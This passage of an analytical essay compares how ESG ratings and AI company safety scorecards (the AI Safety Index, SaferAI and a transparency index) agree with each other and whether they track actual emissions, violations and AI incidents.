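### More disclosure can mean more disagreement

*Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of the Beholder?* (Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi, 2022) found that raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more about ESG matters, contrary to the hope that more disclosure would bring agreement. The result held when the study followed the same companies over time, and when it used new laws that forced companies to disclose.

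More disclosure may lead to more disagreement because raters have to decide what the disclosures mean. When a company publishes nothing, raters have little choice but to assume the worst or fill in a default, and they may well arrive at similar scores.

Christensen and co-authors also found that raters disagree more about outcomes than about policies, and that disclosure increases disagreement more for outcomes. The category scores in *Aggregate Confusion* loosely fit this pattern, with an average correlation of 0.55 for environmental policy and 0.36 for water. Raters can more easily agree on whether a company has a water policy than on whether it uses water well. High agreement may therefore partly reflect that raters are grading what is easy to grade, so it isn't necessarily a sign of quality.

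Both findings complicate Berg and colleagues' advice that regulators should harmonise what companies disclose. The findings and the advice are compatible if the effect of disclosure depends on its form. Raters have less to disagree about when companies count tonnes of emissions under a single accounting rule, but more when companies publish longer sustainability reports.

### Whether combined ratings carry a signal

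To show that the raters' scores share a common component, Berg and colleagues treat each score in *The Signal in the Noise* as the company's true ESG performance plus noise. Noise in a score makes its relationship with anything else look weaker than it is. In the simplest case:

measured effect = true effect × (1 − share of noise in the score)

If 60 percent of the variation in a score is noise, the measured effect is only 40 percent of the true one.

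To get around this, they first predict one rater's scores from those of up to seven others. The prediction keeps what the raters have in common and drops what is peculiar to that one rater. They then test whether the predicted scores are associated with higher stock returns, controlling for industry, time and financial variables. The estimated effect more than doubles and becomes statistically significant. The increase is close to what the formula predicts, since correcting for 60 percent noise multiplies the effect by 2.5.

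The method works only if the raters' errors are independent. If all the raters believe the same glossy report, their shared error survives the first step and is mistaken for real information about the company. *Aggregate Confusion* warns that averaging several raters may not remove errors, because the errors aren't random. A rater effect peculiar to one rater would do little damage here, but a company's general reputation would do a lot if it influences every rater.

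### How closely AI scorecards agree

Three AI scorecards overlap enough to compare: the AI Safety Index, SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which uses 100 indicators of what developers disclose. The ranks in the last column follow the order in which that paper lists the companies, which is consistent with the scores it reports.

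| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (0–4.3) | SaferAI | Transparency index, place among 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | 4 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | 7 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | 5 (as Google) |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | 9 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | not rated | not rated |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | not rated | 10 |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | joint last |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | not rated | 8 |
| Mistral | 0.33 | not rated | 11 |

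The scales differ, so it makes sense to compare the order in which the scorecards place the companies. Spearman's rank correlation does this:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of companies that both scorecards rate. The AI Safety Index and SaferAI have five in common, and their rankings of these are the same except that Google DeepMind and Meta swap places. Each of those two companies differs by one rank, so the squared differences sum to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The correlations for the other pairs use the same formula. The ranking for the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index comes from Fortune (2025).

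| Pair | Shared companies | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index (July 2026) and SaferAI | 5 | 0.90 |
| AI Safety Index (December 2025) and SaferAI | 5 | 0.70 |
| AI Safety Index (July 2026) and transparency index | 8 | 0.79 |
| AI Safety Index (December 2025) and transparency index | 7 | 0.71 |
| SaferAI and transparency index | 6 | 0.54 |

On their face, these figures suggest that AI raters agree more than ESG raters do. The difference remains when both are measured with Pearson correlations, which compare the scores themselves. Berg and colleagues use these for ESG ratings, and the Pearson correlation between the July index and SaferAI is 0.87.

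But small changes in rank shift the figures a great deal. Between December and July, Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the AI Safety Index and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. That alone raises the correlation with SaferAI from 0.70 to 0.90, with the SaferAI scores unchanged. The December edition is also the fairer match by date, because the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for it on 8 November 2025, and Stelling and colleagues assessed the version of Anthropic's framework that applied before February 2026. SaferAI has since updated its ratings in July 2026.

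With only five companies, two raters who ordered them at random would reach a correlation of 0.9 or more about once in 24 attempts. With eight companies, a rough 95 percent confidence interval around a correlation of 0.79 runs from about 0.2 to above 0.9, which includes every correlation Berg and colleagues found between ESG raters.

The mix of companies also makes it easier for AI safety raters to agree. The AI Safety Index covers Anthropic, which publishes a great deal, and several companies without a safety framework. Almost any method that rewards published safety work will rank Anthropic above those companies. The ESG comparison includes only the 924 companies that all six raters cover, which Berg and colleagues note tends to leave out weaker performers. Raters are less likely to agree on the order of companies that are similar.

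### Why SaferAI puts Meta above Google DeepMind

The published detail is enough to trace the one swap between SaferAI and the AI Safety Index.

| Scorecard | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| SaferAI | 20% | 21% |
| AI Safety Index, overall | C | D+ |
| AI Safety Index, Safety Frameworks only | C | C− |
| AI Lab Watch | 20% | 5% |
| Transparency index, place among 13 | 5 | 9 |

Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to scope. The other scorecards also credit work outside the frameworks, such as safety research and model documentation. Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on modelling how a risk could lead to harm and on monitoring models after release. Google DeepMind's relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which SaferAI marks down.

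The same pattern appeared in an earlier round of SaferAI's ratings, which gave Meta 22 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent, according to a news report reproduced on the website Longterm Wiki.

Weights matter too, more than the 6 percent for ESG ratings would suggest, because changing them can reverse a ranking while hardly affecting the correlation. SaferAI gives its four headings equal weight. Meta leads Google DeepMind by 1 point on identifying risks, 6 on analysing them and 3 on governance, but trails by 7 on treating them. If SaferAI raised the weight of risk treatment from a quarter to a third and split the rest equally among the other headings, Google DeepMind would rank just ahead.

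Scope can't explain all of the disagreement, though. The AI Safety Index's reviewers worked from SaferAI's indicators and evidence when they graded frameworks but still gave Google DeepMind the better grade. They may have read the same commitments differently or cared about different ones. The documents had also changed, and the Future of Life Institute notes that Google DeepMind's updated framework now covers manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models. Outsiders can't tell which of these mattered most without the reviewers' individual grades.

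### Agreement from shared sources and shared habits

The highest correlation in the comparison, 0.90, is between the two scorecards that share indicators and evidence. Similarly, KLD and MSCI had little room for measurement divergence because they used common data. The lowest correlation, 0.54, is between SaferAI and the transparency index, a pair with no declared overlap of that kind. It happens to match the average correlation between ESG raters.

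Shared evidence may not explain the difference. Across the five companies that all three scorecards rate, the July index agrees equally well with the transparency index and SaferAI, at 0.90, while SaferAI and the transparency index reach 0.70. The lower figure of 0.54 for SaferAI and the transparency index is partly due to Amazon, which only those two rate. The rankings therefore can't show how far to discount the agreement between the AI Safety Index and SaferAI.

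AI Lab Watch's ratings aren't fully independent of the Future of Life Institute's either, because the institute uses AI Lab Watch's record of companies' safety research for one indicator. When both rate Google DeepMind above Meta, they may be relying on some of the same papers.

Raters can also agree because they reward the same habits. The five companies that answered the institute's survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai) are also the top five in the July index. xAI, which had answered for earlier editions, didn't answer this time and fell three places. Answering is itself a minor indicator. The larger effect would come from the evidence the answers supply for other indicators. Wan and colleagues likewise find that companies score considerably higher when they prepare their own transparency reports. This resembles the questionnaire problem that S&P Global described to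 Berg and colleagues.

Cooperation could be a sign that a company takes safety seriously. But cooperation can't fully explain the rankings, because Anthropic came first in the transparency index among the companies that both scorecards cover, even though Wan and colleagues had to gather its information themselves. Still, two scorecards that both favour companies with staff to answer questions will tend to agree, whether or not those companies are safer.

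Raters may also let their general opinion of a company affect each grade they give it, which is called a rater effect. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind take the top three places in all six domains of the AI Safety Index, from Current Harms, which relies heavily on benchmarks, to Governance and Accountability. SaferAI's scores differ much more between categories. Microsoft gets 7 percent for identifying risks and 28 percent for treating them, while xAI gets 22 percent for identifying them and 5 percent for treating them. The consistent results in the index could reflect a rater effect or companies that do well in every domain.

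The two organisations divide the work in a way that should limit the problem, although scorers still know whose documents they are reading. The institute assigns reviewers to domains that suit their expertise. At SaferAI, one researcher first scored three of the four headings for every company, while another scored governance. Neither organisation gives each analyst their own set of companies, the arrangement Berg and colleagues suspected of causing the problem.

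Differences in scope may not be the main reason the AI Safety Index and the transparency index disagree. If they were, the AI Safety Index's Information Sharing domain should match the transparency index better than its overall score does. It matches slightly worse, at 0.75 compared with 0.79, mainly because of DeepSeek, which ranks fourth of the eight shared companies in the transparency index but joint last for information sharing. Even in this comparison the scopes are far from identical, because Wan and colleagues ask about training data, computing power and energy use, while the institute counts signatures on voluntary commitments.

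### What would settle whether the agreement is real

The easiest useful step would be for the Future of Life Institute to release its reviewers' individual grades without their names. Researchers could then calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the panel and test for a rater effect as Berg and colleagues did, by checking whether reviewers who grade a company generously in one domain also do so in the others. Readers might recognise the reviewers, since there are only seven and their specialities are public, so a third party could instead run the calculation in private and publish the result.

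Stelling and colleagues could help in a similar way by publishing first-round scores from at least two people working separately. They revised their scores until little disagreement remained, which probably made the scores more consistent but also removed the evidence of how far two careful readers of the same framework differ.

The AI Safety Index and the transparency index both cover bug bounties, system prompts, whistleblower protection and outside testing before release. Without new access, researchers could compare the two item by item to see whether they record the same facts for the same company on the same date. The indexes may differ even on these facts, since ESG raters' data on whether a company's chair and chief executive are different people had a correlation of only 0.59.

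Rating more companies would also help. A rank correlation of 0.54, like the one between SaferAI and the transparency index, is statistically significant at the 5 percent level only with about 14 or more shared companies. SaferAI already rates Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, none of which is in the AI Safety Index. It also ranks the Emirati company G42 third, after helping to write G42's framework, so a second rating of G42 would be especially useful. More raters are appearing too. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions a separate assessment of developers' risk management from UC Berkeley in April 2026, which would be a useful check to the extent that its researchers gathered their own evidence.

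The work of Christensen and co-authors suggests that companies that disclose nothing are easy to score. If so, some of today's agreement comes from companies that have published no framework. As Mistral, DeepSeek and others publish theirs, raters will have to judge how good the documents are. If they still agree then, that would be much more impressive than a correlation of 0.9 across five companies.

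## Whether ESG ratings track emissions and other harm

Two raters can agree about a company and both be wrong, so researchers who want to know whether ratings track harm have to compare them with companies' actual emissions, legal violations and spills. They have done this for ESG ratings since at least 2007, and most of the results have been poor. The exceptions suggest which parts of a rating contain information about harm.

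### Records that raters don't produce

Comparing ESG ratings with actual harm requires records kept by someone other than the rater. To measure toxic pollution, American researchers use the Toxics Release Inventory, to which companies report the pounds of toxic chemicals their facilities release, transfer or produce as waste. The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures about two years later. To measure lawbreaking, researchers can use Violation Tracker, a database in which the nonprofit Good Jobs First records penalties imposed by more than 50 federal agencies.

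ESG ratings are harder to check against carbon emissions, because most American companies don't have to publish their emissions. Only about 20 percent of the North American companies in the data firm Trucost's database disclose theirs, and Trucost estimates the rest. Estimates based on industry averages hide differences between companies in the same industry, which are often what researchers want to test.

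Elmalt, Igan and Kirti (2021) get around this in *Limits to Private Climate Change Mitigation*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, by studying companies that extract fossil fuels or make cement. The Climate Accountability Institute, a research nonprofit, calculates these companies' emissions from the amounts they produce. Shell, for example, produced 666 million barrels of oil in 2017. At 0.3714 tonnes of carbon dioxide per barrel, that comes to 247 million tonnes, including emissions from customers burning the oil. Shell's gas adds another 208 million tonnes.

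Violation Tracker omits offences that no inspector noticed, and the Toxics Release Inventory omits factories outside the United States. But a company can't change its figures in either by writing a better sustainability report.

### Three claims that sound alike

Someone who says that ESG ratings don't track emissions could mean any of three things.

- **Levels:** companies with high ratings emit as much as companies with low ones.
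- **Changes:** companies with high ratings don't reduce their emissions faster.
- **Similar companies:** even among companies of the same industry and size, those with high ratings emit no less.

An invented example shows how one of these can be true and another false.

| Company | ESG score (0–10) | Tonnes of carbon per $1 million of revenue, last year | This year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power company A | 9 | 1,900 | 2,000 |
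| Power company B | 3 | 3,200 | 3,000 |
| Software firm C | 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Software firm D | 3 | 15 | 15 |

In both industries, the company with the higher score emits less, so the rating ranks similar companies correctly. Yet across all four companies, the correlation between the score and this year's emissions is only about −0.2, because emissions differ much more between power and software than within either industry. The rating also tracks changes in emissions poorly. Company A's emissions rose by 5 percent, while those of company B, which has a much lower score, fell by 6 percent.

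### Carbon levels

Scientific Beta, a firm that designs stock market indices, tested whether companies with higher ESG scores have lower carbon intensity, which is emissions relative to a company's size, usually its revenue. It used 25 ESG scores from providers including MSCI, Moody's and Refinitiv, according to Sustainability Beat's *High-scoring ESG companies have similar pollution rates to lower-ranked peers* (2023). Scientific Beta's *Green Dilution* (2023) reports little or no relation between the scores and carbon intensity, even for scores that cover only environmental matters.

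Felix Goltz, the firm's research director, told the press that a company with high emissions can be very good at governance or keeping its employees happy. That explains the overall ratings but not the environmental scores. A likelier explanation for those is that many raters compare companies only with others in their industry, as in the invented example.

The firm also calculated what happens when investors try to pursue high ESG scores and low carbon in the same portfolio. It calls the result green dilution:

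green dilution = 1 − (carbon reduction when pursuing both goals / carbon reduction when pursuing low carbon alone)

Scientific Beta (2023) estimates that investors who choose shares on both carbon intensity and ESG scores lose, on average, 92 percent of the carbon reduction they would get by choosing on carbon alone. If choosing on carbon alone would halve a portfolio's carbon intensity, adding ESG scores at that average loss would leave a cut of 4 percent. The 92 percent is the share of the reduction lost, not a correlation. It depends on how the investor combines the two goals, and an investor who gave ESG scores less weight would presumably lose less.

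*Scientific Beta* (Financial Investigator, 2023) reports that simply dropping companies with low ESG scores from a portfolio hardly changes its carbon intensity. If those companies emitted more for their size, removing them should have lowered it.

Scientific Beta sells indices, so it has a commercial interest in how investors build portfolios, but Elmalt and colleagues reach a compatible result with different data. The fossil fuel and cement companies they study have better ESG and environmental ratings than listed companies in other industries. In a November 2021 revision, Elmalt and colleagues add that the scores don't capture differences in emissions levels among these large emitters either.

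The claim about levels therefore looks right for carbon. This matters a lot to an investor who thinks a portfolio of highly rated companies is low-carbon.

### Toxic pollution among similar companies

In one of the oldest tests, *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2009) examined KLD's environmental ratings, then the ones academics used most. KLD gave companies a yes or no on seven environmental "strengths", such as pollution prevention and recycling, and seven "concerns", such as hazardous waste and regulatory problems. Users often subtracted the number of concerns from the number of strengths to get a single score.

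In the 2007 working paper, the sample is 588 large American companies that KLD rated at least once between 1991 and 2003. Chatterji and colleagues compared the ratings with toxic emissions, penalties under nine environmental laws, and major spills of oil or chemicals. They ran two kinds of regression:

later harm = effect of rating + size + industry + year

later harm = effect of rating + earlier harm + size + industry + year

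The first equation shows whether the rating alone predicts which companies will do more harm than similar companies. The second shows whether the rating adds any predictive information beyond a company's past record.

The single score predicted pollution, penalties and spills, so ratings can be informative even among similar companies. But all the information came from the concerns, and companies with more strengths were no cleaner afterwards. One additional concern had the following effects.

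| Outcome | Compared with similar companies | Also allowing for earlier harm |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | nearly three times as high | 33% higher |
| Total value of penalties | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Penalties per year | 1.23 instead of 1.06 | 1.15 instead of 1.06 |
| Chance of a major spill | 16.6% instead of 14.0% | 16.1% instead of 14.0% |

KLD's concerns were close to an outcome measure. For example, KLD recorded a concern about regulatory problems when a company had recently paid substantial fines or had a pattern of disputes under environmental law. Its strengths mostly measured good practices. Therefore, only the concerns, which described past harm, predicted harm.

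KLD's strength ratings may have some predictive value. Companies with a strength in pollution prevention had somewhat lower emissions, lower penalties and fewer spills, though the differences were too small to rule out chance. Companies that KLD praised for their plants and equipment did have significantly fewer spills. Chatterji and colleagues also note that they measured only bad outcomes, so strengths could have predicted benefits they didn't measure, such as cleaner products. Even so, it is a problem that the pollution prevention rating didn't reliably predict pollution.

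KLD's recorded concerns missed many heavy polluters. Chatterji and colleagues found that KLD had recorded a concern about substantial emissions for only 53 percent of the companies in the top 3 percent for toxic emissions relative to sales. KLD had recorded one for 81 percent of the companies with the highest total emissions, perhaps because these companies were better known.

An investor could have predicted a company's toxic emissions better from its earlier emissions than from KLD's ratings. A model using KLD's 14 ratings had an adjusted R² of 0.745, where 0 means the model explains none of the variation in emissions and 1 means it explains all of it. A model using earlier emissions instead reached 0.831, and adding the ratings raised that to 0.832. The ratings seem to have added very little information to the public record.

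This weakens the case for practice scores, because KLD's strengths were supposed to show how well managers were preparing for the future. But KLD's ratings came from a crude 1990s checklist, so evidence about them doesn't show what a modern rating with hundreds of indicators can do.

### ESG funds and broken laws

Another way to test ratings is to look at the investors who rely on them. Columbia Business School describes a study by Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal that compared 147 US mutual funds presented as ESG investments between 2010 and 2018 with 2,428 ordinary funds from the same financial firms and years.

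For each fund, they worked out how much of its money was in companies that broke the law in a given year:

share in violators = value of holdings in companies with violations / value of all holdings

A fund with $10 in companies that violated labour law and $30 in companies that didn't would score 0.25. Violations are common enough to make the score informative, since 24 percent of companies in the underlying data committed at least one in a typical year.

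The ESG funds held more shares in companies that broke labour laws than the other funds did. They were about as likely as the other funds to hold companies that broke environmental laws, but those companies paid higher penalties. The ESG funds did somewhat better on consumer protection. The companies they held emitted no more or less carbon directly than those in the other funds, but had higher emissions from the energy they bought and from their suppliers and customers.

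Larger companies have more workplaces to inspect and may well collect more violations for that reason alone. Raghunandan and Rajgopal adjusted for the industries a fund invested in, but their main comparison doesn't appear to adjust for company size. The result is therefore better evidence that ESG funds failed to select law-abiding companies than that they picked unusually bad ones.

The ESG funds did hold companies with higher scores from KLD and from Asset4, the forerunner of Refinitiv's ratings. But Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that a company's violations didn't lower these scores. They also found that companies that published their carbon emissions got higher scores, regardless of how high those emissions were relative to revenue. The test of violations and disclosure seems to follow each company over time, so it mainly shows that a company's score doesn't fall when its violations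 increase. Habitual offenders may still have lower scores to begin with.

Funds with Morningstar's Low Carbon label, which depends partly on emissions data, did hold companies with lower direct emissions relative to revenue. But those companies broke environmental laws about as often as companies in ordinary funds.

### Changes in emissions

An investor might still invest in a high emitter that is improving quickly. Elmalt and colleagues test whether ESG scores identify such companies. They compare emissions growth with Refinitiv scores for 52 investor-owned companies in 20 countries. These companies together account for nearly 30 percent of the world's carbon emissions since 2002.

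Companies with better scores had slightly slower emissions growth, but the link came mostly from governance scores, not environmental ones. In the April 2021 version, the link was no longer statistically significant when Elmalt and colleagues compared companies within the same country or followed a single company over time. In the November revision, they write only that it weakens substantially. The comparison over time matters most here because it shows whether a company that started cutting its emissions could expect a better score, and on average it couldn't.

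With 52 companies, the study could miss a modest effect, so Elmalt and colleagues also calculate how much difference their largest estimated effect would make. Under one set of climate scenarios, the chance of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees would fall below 50% in 14 years if emissions kept growing as before. If all the large emitters improved their scores by two standard deviations, a very large improvement, the associated slowdown in emissions growth would extend this to 16 years.

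Almost all of these companies produce fossil fuels, so differences between industries can't explain the result as easily as they can for carbon levels. The outcome measure may still be slightly unfair to the ratings, because it rises whenever a company sells more oil, even if the company has cut leaks and run its wells more cleanly. A rater might reasonably give credit for those improvements.

Scores did respond to companies' self-reported climate initiatives. Elmalt and colleagues conclude that the scores tend to reflect what companies say they do or will do about their carbon footprints.

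Raters may also be slow to act on changes they have noticed. MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* summarises evidence that MSCI's review committees often adjusted scores to keep companies from moving to a different letter rating. Some companies kept their rating even though the underlying data supported an upgrade or downgrade. In a reply to what appears to be the same research, MSCI objects that outsiders couldn't fully reproduce its scoring for 2014 to 2022 and overlooked a change of method in 2020, and says that its distribution of scores contradicts the paper's argument. If the researchers are right, letter ratings would lag behind companies' conduct even if MSCI measured that conduct perfectly.

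The KLD study is the main evidence that ratings do track changes in emissions. Chatterji and colleagues found that KLD's concern ratings predicted later emissions even after controlling for earlier ones, which amounts to predicting a change. But the ratings improved R² by only 0.001, so they added very little to the prediction. The claim that ratings don't track changes is well supported for carbon and large emitters, but less so for other industries, where reliable figures are scarcer.

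### Promises, disclosure and size

If ratings reward what companies say, companies that do worse than average could even get high scores. Dennis Bams and Bram van der Kroft of Maastricht University tried to separate the sustainability performance that companies had promised from what they had achieved. Their sample covered 7,232 companies between 2003 and 2020, according to Board Agenda (2022).

Bams and van der Kroft (2022), in *Tilting the wrong firms?*, found that ratings from Refinitiv, MSCI and FTSE were inversely related to actual performance. Companies that promised more received higher ratings, but the promised improvements hadn't materialised up to 15 years later. The 15-year result must rest on promises from the first few years of the sample, since those made after 2005 hadn't had 15 years to come true by 2020. Maastricht University's summary of the research, *ESG rating often turns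 out to be an empty promise*, is milder, describing the ratings as based only to a very small extent on actual performance.

The December 2022 version of the paper had a subtitle about inflated ESG ratings. *Tilting the wrong firms?* (Bams and van der Kroft, 2026) now focuses on companies in transition, and argues that many investors choose these companies because they hope for improvement. This makes the investors look less naive. A high rating for a company that performs badly isn't necessarily a mistake if it correctly forecasts that the company will improve. However, the 2022 version gives reason to doubt that such forecasts come true.

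A more recent study, summarised by the asset manager Mirova's research centre, found a similar pattern. ESG scores from LSEG, which now owns Refinitiv, correlate at 0.57 with what companies claim about their environmental efforts and at −0.26 with what they actually do. Between 2015 and 2023, companies' apparent environmental performance rose by about 40 percent on average, while their real performance hardly changed.

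The −0.26 correlation is weak, and some of it could come from large companies or dirty industries, which have more to report and more reason to report it, so it isn't proof that a high score is a reason to suspect a company. It is consistent with the other studies' main finding that scores are much more closely related to companies' claims than to their results.

Several of the least favorable results concern one family of ratings, successively named Asset4, Thomson Reuters, Refinitiv and LSEG, so the studies are less independent of one another than they appear. But Bams and van der Kroft's results for MSCI and FTSE, and Scientific Beta's for MSCI and Moody's, show that the problem isn't confined to one supplier.

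Rewarding disclosure also tends to favour large companies, which can afford more staff to write reports and answer raters' questions. *Size bias in refinitiv ESG data* (Dobrick, Klein and Zwergel, 2023) documents such a bias. A 2020 paper that Klein and Zwergel co-wrote showed that scores from the same family rise with a company's size, its resources for providing ESG data and the amount of data it makes available. *Evaluating ESG performance* (2024) also finds that larger companies score higher in a sample of 4,525 American companies.

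Company size could produce a misleading correlation between ESG scores and harm. Large companies usually emit more in total, so if they also score higher because they have larger reporting departments, high scores will correlate with high emissions. Researchers can reduce the problem by dividing emissions by revenue or comparing companies of similar size. It is harder to tell whether large companies score higher because they report more or because they are better managed.

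The strength of the size bias varies by rating agency and industry. *The influence of firm size on ESG score controlling for ratings agency* (Gregory, 2024) finds that scores rise with company size at every agency it examines, but that many combinations of agency and industry show no significant relationship. Size is therefore a reason to check comparisons between large and small companies, but a poor general explanation for why ratings fail to track harm.

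In *Measuring corporate environmental performance*, Delmas and Doctori-Blass ranked the same companies using two kinds of evidence. The order changed significantly when they used toxic releases and legal compliance instead of the quality of environmental policies and disclosure. An investor choosing between a company with good policies and one with low emissions would have had to decide which kind of evidence to use.

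### What agreement between raters can predict

The best recent evidence in favour of ratings comes from Serafeim and Yoon's *Stock price reactions to ESG news* (2022), which tested whether ratings predict how the press will later cover a company on ESG matters. According to Mirova's *Stock Price Reactions to ESG News*, the study combined daily news about thousands of companies up to 2018 with ratings from MSCI, Sustainalytics and Thomson Reuters.

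Serafeim and Yoon found that companies with higher consensus ratings later received better ESG news coverage. The consensus predicted news less well for companies on which the raters disagreed, as one would expect if disagreement is partly noise. In a companion paper, they found that a company's ESG score also predicts its later news, and that share prices react mostly to news that the score didn't lead investors to expect.

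News coverage measures harm only indirectly. A company gets good coverage for announcing a climate target as well as for meeting one, and bad coverage only if a journalist finds out about the damage. Raters also read the news, so a company with a good reputation could get high scores this year and favorable coverage next year without being any cleaner. A record of spills or injuries is less exposed to this problem, because the size of an oil spill doesn't depend on the company's reputation.

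Still, the result is strong evidence that ratings are not pure noise. They predict something about a company's public record, and some of that record concerns real misconduct. A stronger test would use only news about independently verifiable events, such as court judgments and industrial accidents.

### The reply that ratings measure financial risk

MSCI can answer most of these studies by pointing out that it rates financial risk, not harm. *The ESG Mirage* (Simpson, Rathi and Kishan, 2021), a Bloomberg Businessweek article, is the best-known test of this answer. It analysed 155 upgrades that MSCI gave to S&P 500 companies between January 2020 and June 2021.

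According to the version of the article that BloombergQuint published, MSCI's ratings measure the risk the world poses to a company, not the risk the company poses to the world. MSCI didn't dispute this. High emissions would hurt a company's rating only if strict regulation seemed likely, while rudimentary business practices could earn an upgrade.

McDonald's is the article's most striking example, and the Danish newsletter Økonomisk Ugebrev quotes it. The company generated 54 million tonnes of greenhouse gases in 2019, mainly through its supply chain. That was more than Portugal emitted and about 7 percent more than the company's own total four years earlier. MSCI upgraded McDonald's in April 2021, citing its environmental practices, but had already dropped carbon emissions from the calculation of the company's rating.

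The journalists looked only at upgrades, so their work can't show how often MSCI downgraded companies for polluting, and it doesn't measure the correlation between ratings and emissions. According to Ilango (2023), as many as half of the companies in the analysis moved up because MSCI had changed its methodology. The article is strongest as evidence of what MSCI counts, which MSCI and its critics largely agree on.

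MSCI's answer accounts fairly well for the McDonald's case and for the finding that highly rated companies emit as much carbon as others, because MSCI never designed its ratings to identify low emitters.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal read the prospectuses of the 25 largest ESG funds in their sample, which held 97 percent of the sample's money. They found that 22 of the prospectuses treated ESG issues as reasons to buy or avoid a company without mentioning financial consequences. If these funds choose companies using ratings that ignore harm, their customers aren't getting what the prospectus describes, even if the rater's small print is accurate.

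Not every rater can give this answer. Elmalt and colleagues describe Refinitiv's environmental score as meant to reflect how a company's operations affect the environment, so the score fails at its stated purpose if it doesn't identify the companies that reduce their emissions.

Even in a rating of financial risk, measures of good management should predict costly accidents, and KLD's strengths mostly didn't. But the costs in the violation records are often tiny for a large company. The median penalty for breaking labour regulations in Raghunandan and Rajgopal's data was under $20,000. A rating could therefore predict financial risk well and still contain almost no information about whether a company endangers its workers.

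## Whether AI safety scores track what goes wrong

KLD's records of past harm predicted later pollution, while its marks for good practices predicted very little. If AI safety scores work the same way, the parts that record harm should be the most informative, so a score's usefulness depends partly on how much of it consists of such records. Much of the rest is based on company documents, so it also depends on whether companies do what they promise in them.

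### What the 37 indicators record

The Future of Life Institute summarises each of the 37 indicators in its AI Safety Index in a sentence or two. The table groups them by what a company would have to do to earn top marks: publish something (disclosure), promise something (commitment), do something (implemented practice), have its model do well in a test (test result), or avoid causing harm (recorded harm). Its last column shows each category's share of the overall score if reviewers weighted all indicators within a domain equally.

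| Category | Indicators | Number | Share of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Methods for drawing out dangerous capabilities in tests; transparency of whistleblowing policy; system prompts; specifications of model behaviour; G7 reporting; answering the institute's survey; incident reporting; leaders' statements on extreme risks | 8 | 17% |
| Commitment | The four safety framework indicators; existential safety strategy; legal structure; quality of whistleblowing policy; EU code of practice; Seoul summit commitments; superintelligence statement | 10 | 34% |
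| Implemented practice | Dangerous capability tests; trials of how much AI helps people do harm; independent review of tests; outside testing before release; bug bounties; protecting safeguards from fine-tuning; watermarking; user privacy; military use; internal monitoring; safety research; support for outside research; whistleblowing record; engagement with regulation | 14 | 40% |
| Test result | Four benchmark collections | 4 | 7% |
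| Recorded harm | Major safety incidents and response | 1 | 2% |

Several of these classifications are judgement calls. The institute describes the risk treatment indicator as covering whether companies "implement" mitigations, but reviewers grade the text of a published framework, so the indicator belongs with commitments. A company's legal structure could count as a practice, because a charter binds the company in a way that a blog post doesn't. Incident reporting covers both promises to report and actual reports.

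The most important doubtful cases are those that could count as recorded harm. The whistleblowing record includes alleged retaliation against staff, and the military indicator includes the disputed link between Anthropic's model and the school strike in Iran. If both counted as recorded harm, that category would rise from 2 to about 8 percent of the score, while disclosures and commitments would still make up half.

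The 40 percent for implemented practice is also less reliable than it looks, because most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves. For example, reviewers have to take Google DeepMind's word that its payments to outside testers don't depend on what the testers conclude.

### How much a bad record can cost a company

With equal weights, the incident indicator would make up one-ninth of its domain's score and the domain one-sixth of the overall score, so the indicator would account for 1/54 of the overall score. On the institute's scale of 0 to 4.3, a company that went from the best possible incident record to the worst would lose about 0.08 points (4.3 / 54), roughly a quarter of the step between a C and a C+.

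But reviewers set their own weights, and they seem to have given incidents more than an equal share. Google DeepMind and xAI have the same average on three of the four benchmark collections, and xAI does better on the fourth. Yet Google DeepMind got a C for Current Harms and xAI got an F. Those grades are at least 1.3 points apart, and with equal weights the incident record could explain less than half a point of that gap. Watermarking and military use may explain some of the rest, since xAI has no known watermark. Still, the reviewers' comments on xAI focus on its image generator. Researchers say it produced about three million sexualised images in under two weeks, about 23,000 of them depicting children. The Future of Life Institute confirms that documented harms lowered the grades of companies with good benchmark results.

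The reviewers' discretion corrects an obvious flaw in equal weighting, but they must then compare incidents that have no common unit. In the incident record, Mistral is the victim of hackers who stole its source code. DeepSeek left more than a million records, including users' conversations, open to anyone on the internet. Google's entry includes lawsuits over deaths linked to the chatbots of Character.AI, which Google describes as a separate company. Several entries are allegations that no court has tested. Researchers who checked ESG ratings against pollution had a common unit, pounds of toxic chemicals.

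### What the raters say they can't check

The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims. It also says it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor safety work, because companies control what they disclose. It says it may undervalue a company's safety culture because it focuses on documented practices. It thinks it probably understates the harm AI does by relying on benchmarks and known incidents, since many other harms are hard to measure or to attribute to one company. Its examples include effects on education systems, the erosion of users' independent thinking and environmental damage.

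The institute also concludes that stated commitments are an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI. This is a problem for an index in which commitments may make up a third of the score.

SaferAI scores whether a framework contains a commitment, and it explains how a company with a bad process could still score well. The company could define the capability thresholds that SaferAI looks for, but set them so high that a dangerous model never reaches them. It could promise an outside audit and then hire auditors who lack expertise or independence. Stelling and colleagues add that their own scores may encourage companies to make strong promises for the sake of their reputation, and may be too low for a company that does more than it writes down. They say outsiders can't tell these two kinds of company apart without independent audits.

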